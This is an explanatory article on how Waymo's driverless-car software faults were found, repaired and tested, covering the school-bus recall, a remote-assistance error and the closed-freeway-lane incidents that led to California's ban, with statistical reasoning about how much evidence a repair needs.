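Here *D* is the amount of data, *A* is a constant, and *E* is the error that no amount of data would remove, for instance because some objects are hidden. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls. If *E* is small enough to ignore, halving the error takes 4 times as much data when α is 0.5, 10 times as much when it is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much when it is 0.1.

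In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo studied networks that predict other road users' movements and plan the car's own. Using 500,000 hours of driving, they found that performance improved as a power law of compute, the amount of calculation used in training. As compute increased, it was best to increase network size about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If compute is proportional to network size times data, then size should grow as about the 0.6 power of compute, and data as about the 0.4 power. Ten times the compute would therefore call for a network about four times as large and 2.5 times as much data.

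Driving in closed-loop simulation also improved, which suggests that the gains weren't limited to scores on recordings. But the study covers prediction and planning, so it can't show how quickly a detector's misses decline.

BDD100K allows a very rough estimate of how detector error falls with more data. When Yu and colleagues added a quarter more images, all from new clips, average precision rose from 28.1 to 30.7. If error is 100 minus that score, it fell from 71.9 to 69.3. Assuming error follows a power law in the number of images, the exponent is about 0.16, and halving the error would take about 70 times as much data. But two points can't establish a power law, and the new images were also more varied than the old ones.

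Performance in rare cases may improve more slowly than average performance, because an archive contains few of them. If unusual events make up 0.03% of driving, as Waymo estimates, 500,000 hours include about 150 hours of them. Engineers could double that by recording another 500,000 hours of ordinary driving or by selecting another 150 hours of unusual events. *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small increase in data from a rare kind of scene considerably improved driving in such scenes. Targeted collection is therefore probably the better way to repair a known fault, although it can't help with kinds of scene that nobody has identified.

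### Why a repair can pass on stored clips and fail on the road

A repair that works on stored clips may still fail on similar scenes. If the new detector finds the crouching worker in all 60 test clips, it might still miss up to 5% of such workers by the 3/*n* rule. That figure assumes the clips are typical and come from different roadworks.

A repair can also take the car into situations that the clips don't contain. Suppose a car used to stop for a school bus and then drive off too early. When engineers replay the clip, the new version keeps waiting and passes the test. On the road, the car now waits another half minute, during which other cars may overtake it or the software may request advice from a remote assistant. The system could make a mistake in either situation.

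Retraining can damage other abilities because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers. Changing those numbers so that the network detects crouching workers may make it worse at detecting cyclists. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting", and engineers limit the damage by continuing to train on old examples.

An average score can improve even when an update causes new mistakes. Suppose the old detector missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 180. The new version may detect 20 people the old one missed and miss no one new, or it may detect 60 and miss 40 the old one detected. To tell the difference, testers have to compare the two versions' results for each pedestrian and examine any that only the new version misses. If those are all children, the company shouldn't release the update.

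A network that has improved at its own task can still cause problems for the software that relies on it, as Waymo found with school buses.

### The school-bus fault

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way. Waymo reported that the feature had not caused this problem before the release.

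The filing doesn't describe the new prediction method or the tests Waymo ran on it. The new method may well have predicted ordinary traffic better than the old one. To find the fault before release, Waymo would have needed a test in which a car stops for a bus and has to stay stopped until the driver retracts the stop arm.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street to the right of a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

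Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while examining a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritized staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. On 10 December, the company filed safety recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

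In these cases, the car had usually slowed or stopped, so it had detected something that required caution, but it had wrongly determined which rule took priority. A better detector would not have helped much, because a car can identify a bus correctly and still fail to predict what the bus will do next.

### More incidents after the update

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every four days. That rate gives a rough idea of how long the company would have had to wait to check its repair. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of two weeks without a citation would have been only about 3%, so a gap that long would have been fair evidence of some improvement. But to show that citations had become ten times rarer, Waymo would have needed about 125 days without any, not counting school holidays.

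Waymo didn't wait that long to judge its recent fixes. On 5 December, it said it believed they were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had by then complained that five incidents in November came after software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the correction, since the district wrote its letter only three days after the rollout ended.

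Later incidents are harder to explain that way. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update. Another followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any of these that happened before the August release must have had a different cause from the one in the recall.

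On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Recall queries are investigations into whether a company's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes a statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

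Both statements can be true. Suppose 10 incidents happened in the two months before the update and 15 in the nine school months after it. Most would have come after the update, but the monthly number would have fallen by two-thirds. The update may even have completely fixed the fault described in the recall, and cars may have kept passing buses for other reasons. Still, the later incidents show that the repair didn't solve the whole problem.

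Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The record covers only about five months of school, because school buses mostly don't run in summer. A citation also requires somebody to record the car and report it. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event it linked to the fault, and that event led to no citation.

### The missing number of encounters

Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, and it is confident that they do better than human drivers. Humans commit far more violations in total. Waymo cites more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, and School Bus Fleet reports that people committed the vast majority of those in the latest school year.

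Violation totals can't show whether Waymo or human drivers are safer unless we know how often each group met a stopped school bus. Through late January, Waymo averaged roughly one recorded violation per school week in Austin, compared with about 250 for human drivers. If those human drivers met stopped buses 100,000 times a week, their violation rate would be 0.25%.

| Waymo's encounters per week in Austin (hypothetical) | Waymo's violation rate | Compared with human drivers |
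|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | Twice as high |
| 400 | 0.25% | The same |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 60% lower |

Waymo's national figure doesn't help with this, because the recorded violations come from two cities. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. The answer would provide the missing figure, especially if Waymo separated the encounters by city and software version. According to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a post on the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, NHTSA marked its total count of incidents as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin.

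### When the remote assistant is wrong

In one incident after the update, a person made a mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

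Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five had human drivers.

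The NTSB's report is preliminary and doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor picture or looked between flashes of the lights. The question also covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a single "No" was ambiguous.

The software stopped and asked as a precaution, but it then gave too much weight to one reply. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that they are active is still 1%. If wrongly passing the bus is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the car should wait unless that chance is below about 0.1%, so a single "No" is not enough even from an assistant this reliable.

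A second assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.01% if the two made independent mistakes, but they might not if they were looking at the same poor picture. It might be better for the car to keep watching the bus and ignore the "No" while it still detects a stop arm. This would add little delay, since a bus rarely stays at a stop for long.

The incident also shows a limit of testing on recordings. Replaying the cameras' video would test whether the new software stopped for the bus, and this car would have passed that test. To find the failure, Waymo would have had to test the whole system, including what its assistants can see and how the car uses their answers. In its December letter, NHTSA asks about this, including the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car move past a stopped bus.

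### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has now tried several times to stop its cars entering closed freeway lanes.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software and filed a safety recall |
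| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | Cars entered closed lanes | Stopped freeway rides and filed another recall |

In the first recall, 26E035, Waymo gives two possible reasons why its cars entered construction zones in May. The cars failed to recognise the zone, which is a perception failure, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which is a planning failure, or both. Waymo doesn't say how many cars had each problem, so outsiders can't easily judge whether its repair matched the fault.

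According to the filing with NHTSA, the repaired software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might already be in one. This is a sensible backup, because a car can reasonably slow down on weaker evidence than it would need to change lanes or stop. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one.

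Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the cars had the new software by 29 June. The company didn't announce the return of public rides, starting in Phoenix, until the end of July. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim of "advanced scene recognition".

The 11 later entries come from AutoSpies' summary of the second closed-lane recall. The first happened on 1 October, about two months after public rides resumed. The repair may have looked successful until then, but even if Waymo's cars had passed 300 closures in those two months without entering one, their true entry rate could still have been as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule.

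The 13 entries in spring happened on only three dates, so they probably came from a few closures. Software could pass a replay of all 13 by learning how signs and cones were arranged at those closures, then fail at a closure with different signs or wider gaps. A company can also put the dates and locations of planned closures on its map, but crews may set out cones differently from the plan or close another lane at short notice.

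### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from all freeways in the state. The DMV cited two incidents, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone, and on 6 November, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing all the traffic behind them. According to a secondary source, Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back.

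The traffic break would require a different repair from the closed lanes. A patrol car is easy to detect, but the software also has to recognize that officers weaving slowly across a freeway want everyone to stay behind them. Training on more pictures of patrol cars probably wouldn't fix this, but training on recordings of whole traffic breaks might. Engineers could also add a rule.

The DMV called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also noted that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the recent construction-zone entries had caused no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets and filed the second closed-lane recall on 19 November. The Straits Times reported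 that Waymo was still developing a remedy at that point. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

### Keeping cars away from what they can't handle

By stopping freeway rides, the company narrows the car's operating domain to avoid a situation rather than teaching the car to handle it. Waymo did the same after the San Antonio flood, when it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. Such a limit can take effect within hours, even if nobody understands the fault yet.

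A driving restriction works only if the car can obey it without using the ability that has failed. Freeways are on the map, so a car can avoid them even if it can't recognise traffic cones. A rule to avoid construction zones is much weaker, because a car that fails to recognise one won't leave it. That may be why changes aimed at closures didn't stop cars from entering them later, while a complete freeway ban should. A rule to avoid flood water falls in between, because a forecast can warn of heavy rain but not of every flooded dip in the road.

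Austin's school district requested a limit of this kind in November 2025, when it asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running. Waymo refused. The limit would have been easy to enforce because it required only a clock and a school calendar. If buses run four hours a day for 180 school days, Waymo would have lost 720 hours of driving time, or about 8% of the year, though these include busy commuting hours.

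Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Whether that would have been more dangerous depends on the missing encounter figures. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when it has proof that its software is breaking road rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. That would have let it test the correction on real buses with somebody ready to brake. Since Waymo couldn't yet know how well its update worked, a few months of either measure seems justified to protect children.

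A car kept off freeways collects no evidence about whether a freeway repair works, and its detours through city streets take it past more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo is therefore continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can prevent most harm, and when one takes over early, engineers can simulate what the car would have done next.

The DMV will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't published a pass mark. If it wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 road closures, Waymo would have to show them handling about 3,000 different closures without an error, using the software it plans to release.
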